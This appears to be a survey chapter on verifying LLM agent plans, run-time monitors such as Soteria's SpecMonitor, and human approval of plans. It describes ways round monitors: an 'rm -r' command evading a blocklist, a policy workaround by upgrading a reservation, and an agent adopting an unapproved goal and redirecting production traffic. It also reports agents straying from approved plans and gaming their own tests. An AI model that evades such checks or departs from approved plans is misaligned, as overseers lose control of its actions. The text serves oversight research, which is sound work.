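The plans so far have been fixed sequences, but many procedures branch. An airline's agent, for example, has to look up a reservation before it can determine whether it may cancel it. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that proves properties of branching plans before an agent starts, then checks every tool call while the agent works.

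Setting up Soteria for a new kind of work takes a few hours. An LLM reads the organisation's policy and the descriptions of its tools, and drafts two kinds of requirement, which people then check and complete:

- A tool contract has a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its result. A payment tool, for instance, might need a positive amount and promise a confirmation number.
- A policy rule concerns the sequence of calls. It can require one call before another, or require a value to come from a particular source, so that an agent can't make up the amount of a refund.

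One airline rule is that an agent must confirm that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip before cancelling a reservation. In logical notation, with c′ ≺ c meaning that c′ comes before c, the rule is

∀c ∈ Cancel ∃c′ ∈ NoFlown: c′ ≺ c ∧ id(c′) = id(c) ∧ result(c′) = true.

In words, every cancellation needs an earlier check on the same reservation, and the check must have confirmed that no flight has been flown.

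Now suppose a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123. The LLM writes a plan, which in simplified form might be:

```
LOOK UP    get the reservation            -> AGE
AGE        hours = time since booking     -> DECIDE
DECIDE     if hours <= 24                 -> CANCEL
           otherwise                      -> REFUSE
CANCEL     cancel the reservation         -> DONE
```

This plan breaks the rule because it has no step to check whether the customer has already flown. It looks sensible, and it would do no harm for most customers.

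### What Soteria proves about a plan

For each point s in the plan, Soteria works out a condition Σ(s) that covers everything that could be true when the agent reaches s. At DECIDE, for example, Σ contains everything the contracts of the two earlier tools guarantee about their results. Soteria then uses Dafny, an automatic program verifier, to prove three properties.

The first is that every call satisfies its tool's precondition. If the agent calls a tool with precondition P and inputs v on a branch with condition g, Dafny has to prove

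Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v).

The plan must also be unable to get stuck. No point may be unreachable, and wherever the plan branches, at least one branch must be open:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ.

The cancellation plan passes this test because "at most 24 hours" and "otherwise" cover every case. If the LLM had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", neither condition would have covered a booking exactly 24 hours old.

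Finally, every possible run must obey the policy. For this proof, Soteria adds an imaginary log to the plan. The log records the order, inputs and result of each relevant call, and which earlier results each value came from. The policy rules must hold for the log at every end point. On the path to DONE, the log contains a cancellation but no check for flown flights, so Dafny can't prove that the rule holds. Soteria rejects the plan and tells the LLM which rule failed. The LLM can then add the missing check and retry up to eight times.

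Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancellations and refunds. The LLM can use a sub-plan as if it were a single tool. In a test with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed every check with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

Soteria handles conditions that a fixed PDDL plan can't, but it proves less than VAL in one respect, because none of its three properties requires the plan to do what the user asked. The user's goal stays in ordinary language. The contract for the cancellation plan accepts either a cancelled reservation or, if the policy doesn't permit cancellation, an unchanged one, and a plan that refused every request would break no rule.

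The rules also apply to calls rather than to states of the world. In the full-disk example, a rule could require a call confirming that a second copy exists before any customer data is deleted. That would stop `delete(exports)`. But `delete(logs)` would not break the rule even if the logs folder contained a link to the exports, because the call mentions only the logs. He and colleagues' proofs are sound only if the contracts describe the tools correctly, just as checks that use an action model depend on that model being correct.

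### The monitor that checks each call

A proof about the plan applies only if the agent follows the plan. Soteria's executor is an LLM that receives the plan as a list of remaining steps but can still call any tool. Soteria also doesn't require a full proof. If a plan still fails some checks after the last retry, the agent goes ahead with the best version so far and a warning about the unproved rules.

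A program called SpecMonitor therefore checks every call before it runs. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier ones and tests whether the new sequence would break a rule. If the agent tried to cancel RES123 too early, the monitor would block the call and report that the check for flown flights must come first. The agent could then run that check and try again. After each call, the monitor compares the result with the tool's postcondition and stops the task if they don't match, since the contract must then be wrong.

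Blocking alone can leave an agent stuck or looking for another unsafe route, a problem that Dantas and colleagues call the verifier tax. Soteria addresses this by showing the agent what the plan would have done instead. At this stage, the plan mostly helps the agent recover, while the monitor enforces the rules.

Some rules can't be enforced by blocking a call, such as the rule that the agent must read a file back after writing it. Writing the file doesn't itself break the rule, so the monitor can only check at the end whether the agent read it back. The advance proof is more useful here because it can establish that every successful path through the plan includes the read.

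### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which an LLM plays the customer, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon that involve files, documents and command lines. They used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

All four baselines had the policy in the prompt. One had no further protection. NeMo Guardrails used an LLM to judge each call. AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts checked calls against formal rules but had no verified plan.

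Soteria's conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent broke no stated rule, was 100% for every model on every benchmark. No baseline exceeded 93%. The safe success rate is more informative because it measures the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly without breaking any rule. These are the results for Opus 4.6.

| Tasks | Completed, no protection | Safe success, no protection | Safe success, best baseline | Safe success, Soteria |
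|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The LLM judge did poorly here too. On the airline tasks, Opus broke 11 rules without protection and still broke 11 when a second call to Opus judged each action against the full policy. On the retail tasks, the judge reduced violations from 17 to 16.

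Avoiding violations alone can't explain Soteria's gains on the airline and retail tasks, since it also beat the unprotected agent's total completion rate. In 23 retail tasks, Opus without a plan collected all the information it needed but then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change. With Soteria, it always made the change when a task required one. Some of this benefit probably comes from the library of standard procedures, which the baselines didn't have.

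### Most of the conformance comes from the monitor

He and colleagues also tested two of the models on the airline tasks, adding Soteria's parts one at a time. This is the paper's most useful experiment for anyone deciding whether to verify plans in advance.

| System | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Safe success, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Safe success, Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
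| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| With verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| With sub-plans too | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| With the monitor too | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verifying the plan removed only three violations for each model. The monitor removed the rest and produced the largest rise in safe success. When GPT-5.4-mini had the sub-plans, 65 of its 68 plans passed every check, so unverified plans can't explain many of the violations that remained before the monitor was added. More likely, the agents had good plans and departed from them.

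The experiment doesn't include the monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the verified plan adds to the monitor. AgentSpec is the nearest comparison, because it checks calls against a translation of Soteria's rules. On the airline tasks, He and colleagues ran both systems five times with GPT-5.4-mini, giving Soteria three retries per plan instead of eight. Average safe success was 50.8% for Soteria and 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped. Soteria was clearly better on conformance, at 100% against 91.2%. The verified plan may help stronger models more, since Opus had the largest gains, but the main results for Opus come from a single attempt at each task.

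### What 100% conformance measures

He and colleagues measured conformance with the same rules that the monitor enforces, which makes Soteria's perfect score less surprising. Of the 98 rules they list, 96 concern only the call itself or what came before it. If the monitor blocks every call that would break such a rule, no run can break one unless the monitor has a bug. The score shows that the monitor works as designed and that agents can still complete tasks under it, but not whether the rules capture the policy.

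The team also changed the rules while auditing the test results. People had checked the rules clause by clause before the tests, but the team still had to correct some that misstated the policy and add others that were missing. Fixing known mistakes is reasonable, and a company should do the same. But a company that installs Soteria will start with rules that haven't been through these corrections, so its first conformance reports could show 100% even if some of the rules are wrong.

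A few of the published airline rules still look looser than the policy:

- The rule on cancellations accepts any insured reservation. An example plan in the same paper also requires a health or weather reason.
- The policy allows compensation of $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formal rule accepts either amount in both cases, so an agent could pay double for a delay.
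- In one task, an unprotected agent upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. None of the 24 airline rules seems to forbid it, provided that the agent looks up the reservation again after the upgrade and checks for flown flights.

The Toolathlon rules forbid terminal commands containing `rm -rf` and a few similar strings. In the full-disk example, an agent could delete the customer exports with `rm -r exports`, which contains none of those strings. The monitor would allow the command and record no violation.

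Toolathlon is also where some models completed fewer tasks with Soteria. Without protection, Opus completed 13 tasks (30.2%), five of them without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed eight (18.6%), all without breaking a rule. By the same measure, Haiku's completion rate fell from 16.3% to 9.3%, GPT-5.4-mini's stayed the same, and Gemini's rose slightly.

Whether that is a good trade depends on which rules the agent would otherwise have broken. The most common violations on Toolathlon were writing a file without first looking at the folder and not reading the file back afterwards. These checks are good habits, but an agent that skips them may still produce a correct file. Someone who loses five finished tasks to rules like these may reasonably want to relax them. But a single deletion of irreplaceable data could outweigh all 13. Conformance counts both kinds of violation equally,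 so an overseer should ask which rules an agent broke as well as how often.

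## Asking a person to approve the plan

The main reason to ask a person to approve a plan before it runs is that they might know something that is missing from the problem file. For example, a validator can confirm that deleting the logs and the builds frees 27 GB and leaves the customer exports on the disk, but it can't detect that the legal department still needs the logs if nobody has put that in the file.

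### What the reviewer approves

For the full disk, a program could put together a request like this from the PDDL files and the validator's output:

```
Goal          At the end, at least 20 GB is free.
Limit         Customer data is always on the disk or in the archive.
Steps         1. Delete logs     frees 12 GB
              2. Delete builds   frees 15 GB
End state     27 GB free, exports on the disk
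Also changed  logs and builds gone, no copy in the archive
Checks        every step allowed, goal reached, limit kept
```

Fixed templates can translate the goal and the limit into English, as they can when a system reads a goal back to the user. The validator can supply the rest. The "Also changed" line matters most to the reviewer who knows about the legal department, because neither the goal nor the limit mentions the logs.

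That reviewer could delete step 1, but the remaining plan would free only 15 GB and fail the validator's goal test. They could instead add a limit requiring the logs to stay on the disk or in the archive. A solver would then return a different plan, which archives the exports at a cost of 5. Editing the limits is usually better because the reviewer only has to supply the fact they know, and the solver works out the consequences.

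If an LLM writes the plan, the reviewer can also comment on it in ordinary language. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a prototype that displays a plan as a graph of subtasks. When the reviewer adds or deletes a subtask directly, the software makes exactly that change. A comment on the whole plan makes the LLM rewrite it, which may change subtasks the reviewer had already accepted. A comment on a selected part changes only that part. AMBIPOM also lists the subtasks that each revision added or removed, so the reviewer doesn't have to compare the two versions.

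Approval should apply to particular versions of the domain, the problem and the plan. The software can store a hash of each file (a short code computed from its contents) along with the reviewer's name. If a file changes, its hash will no longer match the stored one, and the software can determine whether to request approval again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar principle in agents from OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, which pause before consequential actions and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

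### Plan mode in coding agents

Coding agents already have an approval step, but for plans written in prose. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes how it works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In plan mode, Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan. Except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks, the software blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The user can open the plan in a text editor and change it, tell Claude what to revise, or approve it in one of two ways:

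- **With auto mode:** Claude starts work, and a second model, called the classifier, reviews its actions in place of the user.
- **With manual approval:** Claude starts work, and the user reviews each edit.

xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar feature. It recommends planning first for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and skipping it for obvious bug fixes. The agent can also enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous.

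In Claude Code, approving a plan changes the session's permission mode. The new mode applies to everything the agent does next, not only the steps in the plan, so approving three small edits with auto mode gives Claude as much freedom as approving a complete rewrite. In auto mode, a classifier blocks some actions by default, such as irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. But if the user started the session with permission checks bypassed, the option that approves the plan also turns off nearly all further permission prompts.

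One argument for reviewing whole plans is that people get tired of approving single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. It also describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

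Anthropic published these figures to justify making the classifier the default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The 39% suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't show that they reject the right ones, because many rejections may be requests for a different approach.

Developers don't always do much planning with their agents, either. Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) talked most about reviewing the output afterwards, which is too late to stop an agent from deleting a folder. Close supervision also has a drawback. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) felt that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

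A plan can also omit details that a permission prompt would show. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong argument in a low-level call. "Remove old builds" sounds harmless, but the command might contain the wrong path. The PDDL action `(delete builds)` at least names the folder, although the executor still has to turn it into a command.

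### What happened when people edited plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people in this way improves results. The study recruited 347 people online to supervise an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting alarms and paying a credit card bill, and analysed the results of the 248 who remained after exclusions. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo in a simulated environment. It wrote a numbered plan in prose for each task, then turned each main step into one action. Three of the six plans were flawed.

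Some participants could add, delete, reword and split steps in the plan, but only before execution began. Others could approve, correct or replace each action during execution. Some could do both, and some could do neither.

| Participants could control | Average plan quality (1–5) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 | 54% |
| Actions | 3.8 | 53% |
| The plan | 3.6 | 47% |
| The plan and actions | 3.7 | 56% |

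Participants made all three good plans worse on average, and the fall in plan quality was statistically significant. The differences in correct results were not. In the alarm task, for example, the agent succeeded 95% of the time when participants controlled nothing and 75% when they could edit only the plan.

Editing clearly improved one plan, for a currency exchange. The plan put two transactions in one step, and because the agent took only one action per step, it missed one of them. The agent never completed this task when participants couldn't edit the plan, and completed it 10–13% of the time when they could. All participants had been told in the tutorial that a step must contain only one action. A program would probably have enforced this rule better than the participants did.

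He, Demartini and Gadiraju also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. They counted an answer as well calibrated if the person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted a plan with a lower one. All four groups scored about 50%, which is also what a person would score by trusting all six original plans. Among people who couldn't edit the currency plan, 80–89% trusted it, although it never worked. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

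This measure somewhat overstates the problem. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent still got the right result from the unedited plan in 72–78% of cases, so trusting it was often reasonable.

Approving individual actions helped most in the travel task, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Without plan editing, control over actions raised the success rate there from 6% to 23%. Across all the tasks, participants ended up with 717 perfect plans, but 235 of them still led to wrong results. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right actions but gave at least one a wrong parameter, which approving the plan could not have prevented.

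The study used an old model, and the participants had only a bonus of £0.05 at stake for each good plan or correct result. Current models would write fewer flawed plans, but the good plans were the ones that editing made worse. The participants also had no validator. Rerunning one after every edit could have caught some of the damage, such as the removal of a step that the goal required.

### Six formats for the same solution

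A plan's layout may also affect how easily people find mistakes in it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and factual problems in six formats. They kept 27 problems that it solved correctly in all six, then planted one error in each of 42 solutions. Fifty participants looked for errors in a mixture of correct and altered solutions and chose the format they liked best overall.

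| Format | What the reader sees | Preferred overall | False alarms | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | a plan, then the work | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Plain chain of thought | one step after another | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Least-to-Most | a series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Buffer of Thoughts | a general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
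| Standard I/O | a direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Self-consistency | the majority answer's reasoning, with an agreement score | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

A false alarm means a participant reported an error in a correct solution. Plan-and-Solve was the most popular format, but people found errors much more reliably in a plain chain of thought. Structure alone can't explain this, because Least-to-Most is also highly structured and people located 90.5% of its errors. Perhaps a sensible plan at the top makes readers less suspicious of the work below it.

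The false-alarm rates are based on very few answers. Each participant checked each format only once, so there were at most 50 answers per format, divided between correct and altered solutions. At that sample size, 19.2% must be five false alarms in 26 answers, and 7.7% is probably two in 26. The difference in locating errors is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. Lim and colleagues planted errors in the same arithmetic and logic problems for Plan-and-Solve and the plain chain of thought, which makes that comparison fairer. They planted errors in the factual problems only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts.

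The study has limited relevance to approving an agent's actions. Lim and colleagues recruited participants through announcements in university classes. The "plans" were prose descriptions of how to answer a question, and participants saw them together with the finished solution. No program had checked either one. The results give good reason not to rely on people to find faulty steps in a prose plan, but they don't show how well people would judge the goal of a PDDL plan whose steps a validator had checked.

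### Adjusting the rules in VeriPlan

VeriPlan gives the user a different job. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025), in *VeriPlan*, designed it for people who want an LLM to plan things like a busy week or a dinner party. It uses GPT-4 together with a model checker. The user mostly works on the rules:

1. The user describes the task, and an LLM writes a plan.
2. LLMs extract rules from the description, translate them into temporal logic and then into the language of PRISM, the model checker.
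3. The user reads the rules in ordinary language, ticks the correct ones and asks for new versions of the others.
4. The user sets the strictness of each rule with a slider.
5. The model checker tests the plan and lists the rules it breaks. The LLM can then revise the plan, with up to three attempts in all before the user adjusts the rules.

In one test scenario, which resembles a river-crossing puzzle, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives to another room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together. Checking each stage of such a plan by eye is tedious, and the model checker can do it while the user concentrates on whether the rules are right.

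Lee and colleagues had 12 participants compare the full system with three reduced versions: one without sliders, one without the rule translator, and the LLM alone. Participants rated the full system's plans more highly than those from the version without the translator (p = 0.0011) or the LLM alone (p = 0.0013). They also found the full system more useful than all three reduced versions, though the difference from the version without sliders was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). Ease of use did not differ significantly between the full system and the others. When they couldn't correct the rules, five of the 12 participants gave up after at most two attempts.

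These are all measures of what people thought. Lee and colleagues didn't measure how many plans were correct, or how many wrong rules participants noticed. The sample was also small, and the participants came from university mailing lists.

The model checker's verdict depends on LLM translations of both the rules and the plan. The user reviews only the rules, in English. A formula can be wrong even when its English version is right. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out. But the formula contains a stray "not", so the robot must clean until it finishes or its battery is *not* dead. A fully charged robot could satisfy that without cleaning at all.

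The sliders also carry a risk, because the model checker is less likely to test a softened rule, and a plan that breaks one can still count as valid, with a notice to the user. Participants liked the sliders for personal schedules, but four of them couldn't tell what a given percentage would do. In the counselling scenario, hospital safety rules required an escort for every relative, and one participant set that rule to 70% because they wanted to negotiate. An approval screen for the full disk could reasonably offer a slider for keeping old builds, but not for the rule about customer data.

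### What to leave to the reviewer

The evidence favours having programs check whether the steps follow from the action model and having people check whether the goal and the limits are right. A validator is much better at the first job than the people in these studies were, but it has no information about what the user left out. Filtering plans before a person sees them may also help more than giving them better controls. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions users encountered than on how well they could correct them.

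It is much less certain that people are good at judging goals and limits. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent interface in which users can edit the plan before it starts and must approve irreversible actions. In the second study, participants judged whether an agent's finished answer was correct. They found the most errors with a display that listed the task's requirements and the fewest with a flowchart of the agent's process. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed "reasonable".

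The third study tested a new interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants in the first study often changed their idea of a correct result while the agent worked, which suggests that even a careful approval at the start may not settle what the user wants.

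None of these studies combines a formal goal, a validated plan and a human decision. Reviewers who see the line "goal reached, limit kept" might turn their attention to what is missing, or they might conclude that there is nothing left to check. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could show people approval requests for the full disk in which every plan passes the validator, but some requests have the goal of deleting the exports and some omit the limit on customer data. They could then count how many good and bad requests people reject with and without the line about checks.

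## Making the agent keep to the plan

A reviewer who has approved the plan to delete the logs and then the builds still doesn't know whether the agent will follow it. The plan is evidence of the agent's intentions only to the extent that the agent does. How closely the agent follows the plan depends largely on whether the plan is advice in the executor's prompt or determines which actions the executor can take.

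### Advice and enforcement

When the plan is advice, the LLM reads it along with the rest of the prompt and chooses every action itself. Software can enforce the plan by tracking the current step and refusing any call that doesn't match it. A monitor like Soteria's checks calls against rules instead of the plan. The table shows what would happen to four calls at the start of the approved plan if the only rule were the one about customer data.

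| Call | Plan as advice | Rule monitor | Enforced plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete logs | runs | runs | runs |
| List the files in the builds folder | runs | runs | blocked |
| Archive exports | runs | runs | blocked |
| Delete exports | runs | blocked | blocked |

Archiving the exports breaks no rule, but the reviewer never agreed to it.

Soteria can also enforce plans, in either a strict or a guided mode. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer asks an agent to cancel reservation RES123 and look up RES456, and the agent tries the lookup just before cancelling. Strict mode blocks the lookup because the plan allows only cancelling at that point. Guided mode, which He and colleagues used for their tests, lets the lookup run because it changes nothing and breaks no rule. They recommend strict mode for high-stakes work but don't report how many tasks agents complete in it.

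For the disk, a sensible compromise would be to let the agent read files freely but require every call that changes something to be the next step of the approved plan. The agent could then inspect the builds folder before deleting it but would need new approval to archive the exports.

Restricting an agent to a list of permitted actions does not ensure that it keeps to the plan. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to diagnose a failed deployment but adopts a different goal and directs production traffic to an unreviewed software build. Every action it takes is on the permitted list, so a filter that checks each call separately does not catch the change. The paper's remedy is to check the new goal when the agent proposes it, before any traffic is redirected.

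### How often agents follow their own plans

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, compared three set-ups with the same models and tools:

1. The agent has no declared plan and chooses one action at a time.
2. The model writes a plan, and the same step-by-step agent receives it in its prompt.
3. The model chooses one of four kinds of plan, and a program written for that kind controls the execution.

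The four kinds of plan are a fixed list of steps, a list the model can revise after each step, a tree of subgoals for worker agents, and a set of alternative plans that the program tries separately.

To measure whether agents followed a plan that was only in their prompt, Oota and colleagues wrote a rule-based check. It discards any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action, then tries to match each remaining step to something the agent did. A run passes only if the check can match every step in the declared order. In one household task, the plan was to go to the countertop, take a mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in it. The agent visited two countertops before it found the mug, but the check allows extra actions. If the agent had skipped the sink, the run would have failed.

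The tests covered simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and bug fixes in real software projects (SWE-bench Verified). The ranges below cover the open models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B.

| Benchmark | Runs that kept the declared order | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% |
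| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. They attribute the better results on WebArena to shorter plans. But in their detailed results, WebArena plans average 5.1 to 6.7 steps, depending on the model, which is no shorter than the plans on Mind2Web.

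Longer plans were much harder to follow, partly because a run has to get every step right to pass. But that doesn't fully explain the drop on ALFWorld. Gemma kept to 50% of its plans with four or five steps, which corresponds to a success rate of about 86% per step. At that rate it would have kept to about 36% of its plans with six or seven steps, but it kept to only 5%. The limit of 24 actions per task may be partly responsible, since an agent that has to search for objects can run out of actions before it finishes a long plan.

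The exact percentages are uncertain because it is often unclear whether a run followed a prose plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.35, where 1 is perfect. The automatic check agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is a practical reason to approve formal steps, since two people would rarely disagree about whether an agent had executed `(delete builds)`.

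The results give little reason to expect an agent to follow an approved ten-step plan if it only has the plan in its prompt. The largest closed models may well keep to their plans better than these three.

### What enforcement does for task success

When a program controls the execution, the steps run in the declared order by design, so Oota and colleagues compared task success instead of applying the order check to those runs. These are the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

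| How the agent uses a plan | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44% | 38% |
| Plan in the prompt | 48% | 36% |
| Fixed list, enforced | 56% | 37% |
| List revised after each step | 63% | 40% |
| Tree of subgoals, enforced | 84% | 44% |
| Several plans tried, best run kept | 92% | 40% |
| Kind of plan chosen by the model | 72% | 42% |

The paper's most striking result is that the score on ALFWorld rose from 48%, with the plan in the prompt, to 92%. To reach 92%, the program ran an average of about 3.3 plans per task, each from a fresh start, and an LLM judge chose the best run. The extra attempts don't explain the whole gain, because three runs without a plan, followed by the same judge, reached only 53%. But an agent clearing a real disk can't delete three different sets of folders and then keep the best result, so it would have to try the plans in a sandbox.

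Enforcing a fixed list, the closest match to the plan that a reviewer approves for the disk, helped much less. It raised success by eight points on ALFWorld and one point on SWE-bench. The tree of subgoals did far better, and a reviewer could approve that in advance too, although it leaves the details of each subgoal to a worker agent. The model did worse when it chose the kind of plan for each task than when it always used the best kind.

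Enforcing the order of the steps doesn't ensure that the agent finishes them. The program for fixed lists completed every step in 59% of ALFWorld tasks but only 1% of SWE-bench tasks before it reached its limits. If an agent stopped halfway through the disk plan, the logs would be gone and only 12 GB would be free. A reviewer should therefore consider whether it would be acceptable for the agent to stop at each intermediate state. The validator already computes these states, so the approval screen could list them.

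Oota and colleagues also had an LLM rate the ALFWorld plans before execution. The ratings barely correlated with success on individual tasks, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. When the agent had DeepSeek's plans only in its prompt, the plans received an average rating of 2.84 out of 3, but the agent completed fewer than half the tasks.

### A compliance score for coding agents

An all-or-nothing check treats a run that skipped one step the same as a run that ignored the plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) developed a graded score for how closely a run follows the plan and applied it to 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets an LLM fix bugs. SWE-agent's prompt contains a standard plan, but nothing forces the LLM to follow it. The plan has four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch.

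The score compares the set of phases in the plan, Φ, with the set of phases that occur in the run, R:

- Phase compliance is the share of planned phases that occur: PPC = |Φ ∩ R| / |Φ|.
- Order compliance, POC, is the largest number of planned phases that first occur in the right relative order, divided by |Φ|.
- Phase fidelity falls when the run contains phases outside the plan: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ R|.

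The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3).

In one of the paper's examples, the agent first tried to reproduce the bug at step 1, then navigated the code from step 5, edited it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. All four phases occurred, so PPC = 1. In the plan's order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three numbers, such as 1, 8, 10, so POC = 3/4. If the run contained no phases outside the plan, PPF = 1 and the score is (1 · 0.75 · 1)^(1/3), or about 0.91. The patch didn't fix the bug. Another agent, whose patch also failed, navigated the code, patched it and submitted its work without any testing. By the same formula, its score is (0.5 · 0.5 · 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

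This score is useful for studying how agents work, but it would be a poor safety measure. Suppose each deletion in the disk plan counts as a phase.

| What the agent does | PPC | POC | PPF | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes logs, then builds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Deletes builds, then logs | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Deletes logs, builds, then exports | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.87 |

The agent that destroys the customer exports gets a better score than the one that harmlessly changes the order. An overseer needs to know which unapproved actions the agent took, and an average score doesn't show this.

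The score is at least easy to compute reliably. Two of the paper's authors labelled 320 actions by hand, and they agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the automatic labels (kappa of 0.99). Sorting actions into a few defined phases is much easier than matching them to steps in free text.

### Reminders, bad plans and sensible departures

Liu and colleagues gave eight variations of the plan to four models that have since been superseded: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small.

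Each model fixed fewer bugs without the plan. The effect was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which followed much of the same workflow without being told to, probably because they had learned it in training. High compliance therefore doesn't prove that an agent is following the plan. It may be doing what it would have done anyway, in which case it might not comply with a less familiar plan.

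One test reordered the plan so that patching the code came before reproducing the bug. Devstral-small usually still reproduced the bug first. DeepSeek-V3, which often skips reproduction, tended to follow the new order.

Repeating the standard plan in the prompt every five steps was the simplest improvement. It raised compliance for DeepSeek-V3, left it about the same for the other models, and helped all four fix more bugs. Liu and colleagues suspect that the original plan loses influence as error messages and file contents accumulate in the prompt during long runs.

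Agents did worse overall with a bad plan than with no plan. When the plan left out the step of reproducing the bug, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently and fixed fewer of them than they did without a plan. The models seem to have treated the omission as a hint to skip that step. DeepSeek-R1's results fell the most, but they are weaker evidence because the model often formatted its tool calls incorrectly. An overseer who shortens a plan by removing a precaution, such as checking that a backup exists, may therefore make an agent less likely to take that precaution on its own.

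On a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, compliance fell by an average of 13%. Agents often spent their effort on searching and patching and never reached validation. This comparison used only 31 tasks, chosen because at least one of the models could solve them with the standard plan.

Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing a bug when it was easy and the report contained enough information to find it. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small also ran the project's existing tests, which can reveal a faulty patch, although the plan didn't mention them. Some agents fixed certain bugs only when they had no plan. When the plan required a test to reproduce the bug, they wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing the code to pass it.

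Liu and colleagues therefore recommend treating compliance as a signal to monitor rather than a target to maximise. This is reasonable for bug fixes, where developers can discard a bad patch. It is less suitable for deletions, because the folder may be gone before anyone notices that the agent has departed from the plan.

### Blocking calls at run time

A verifier that rejects unsafe calls can prevent damage even if the agent ignores its plan. But after a rejection, the agent has to find another way to complete the task, which takes extra conversation and computing. The title of *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) refers to this extra work.

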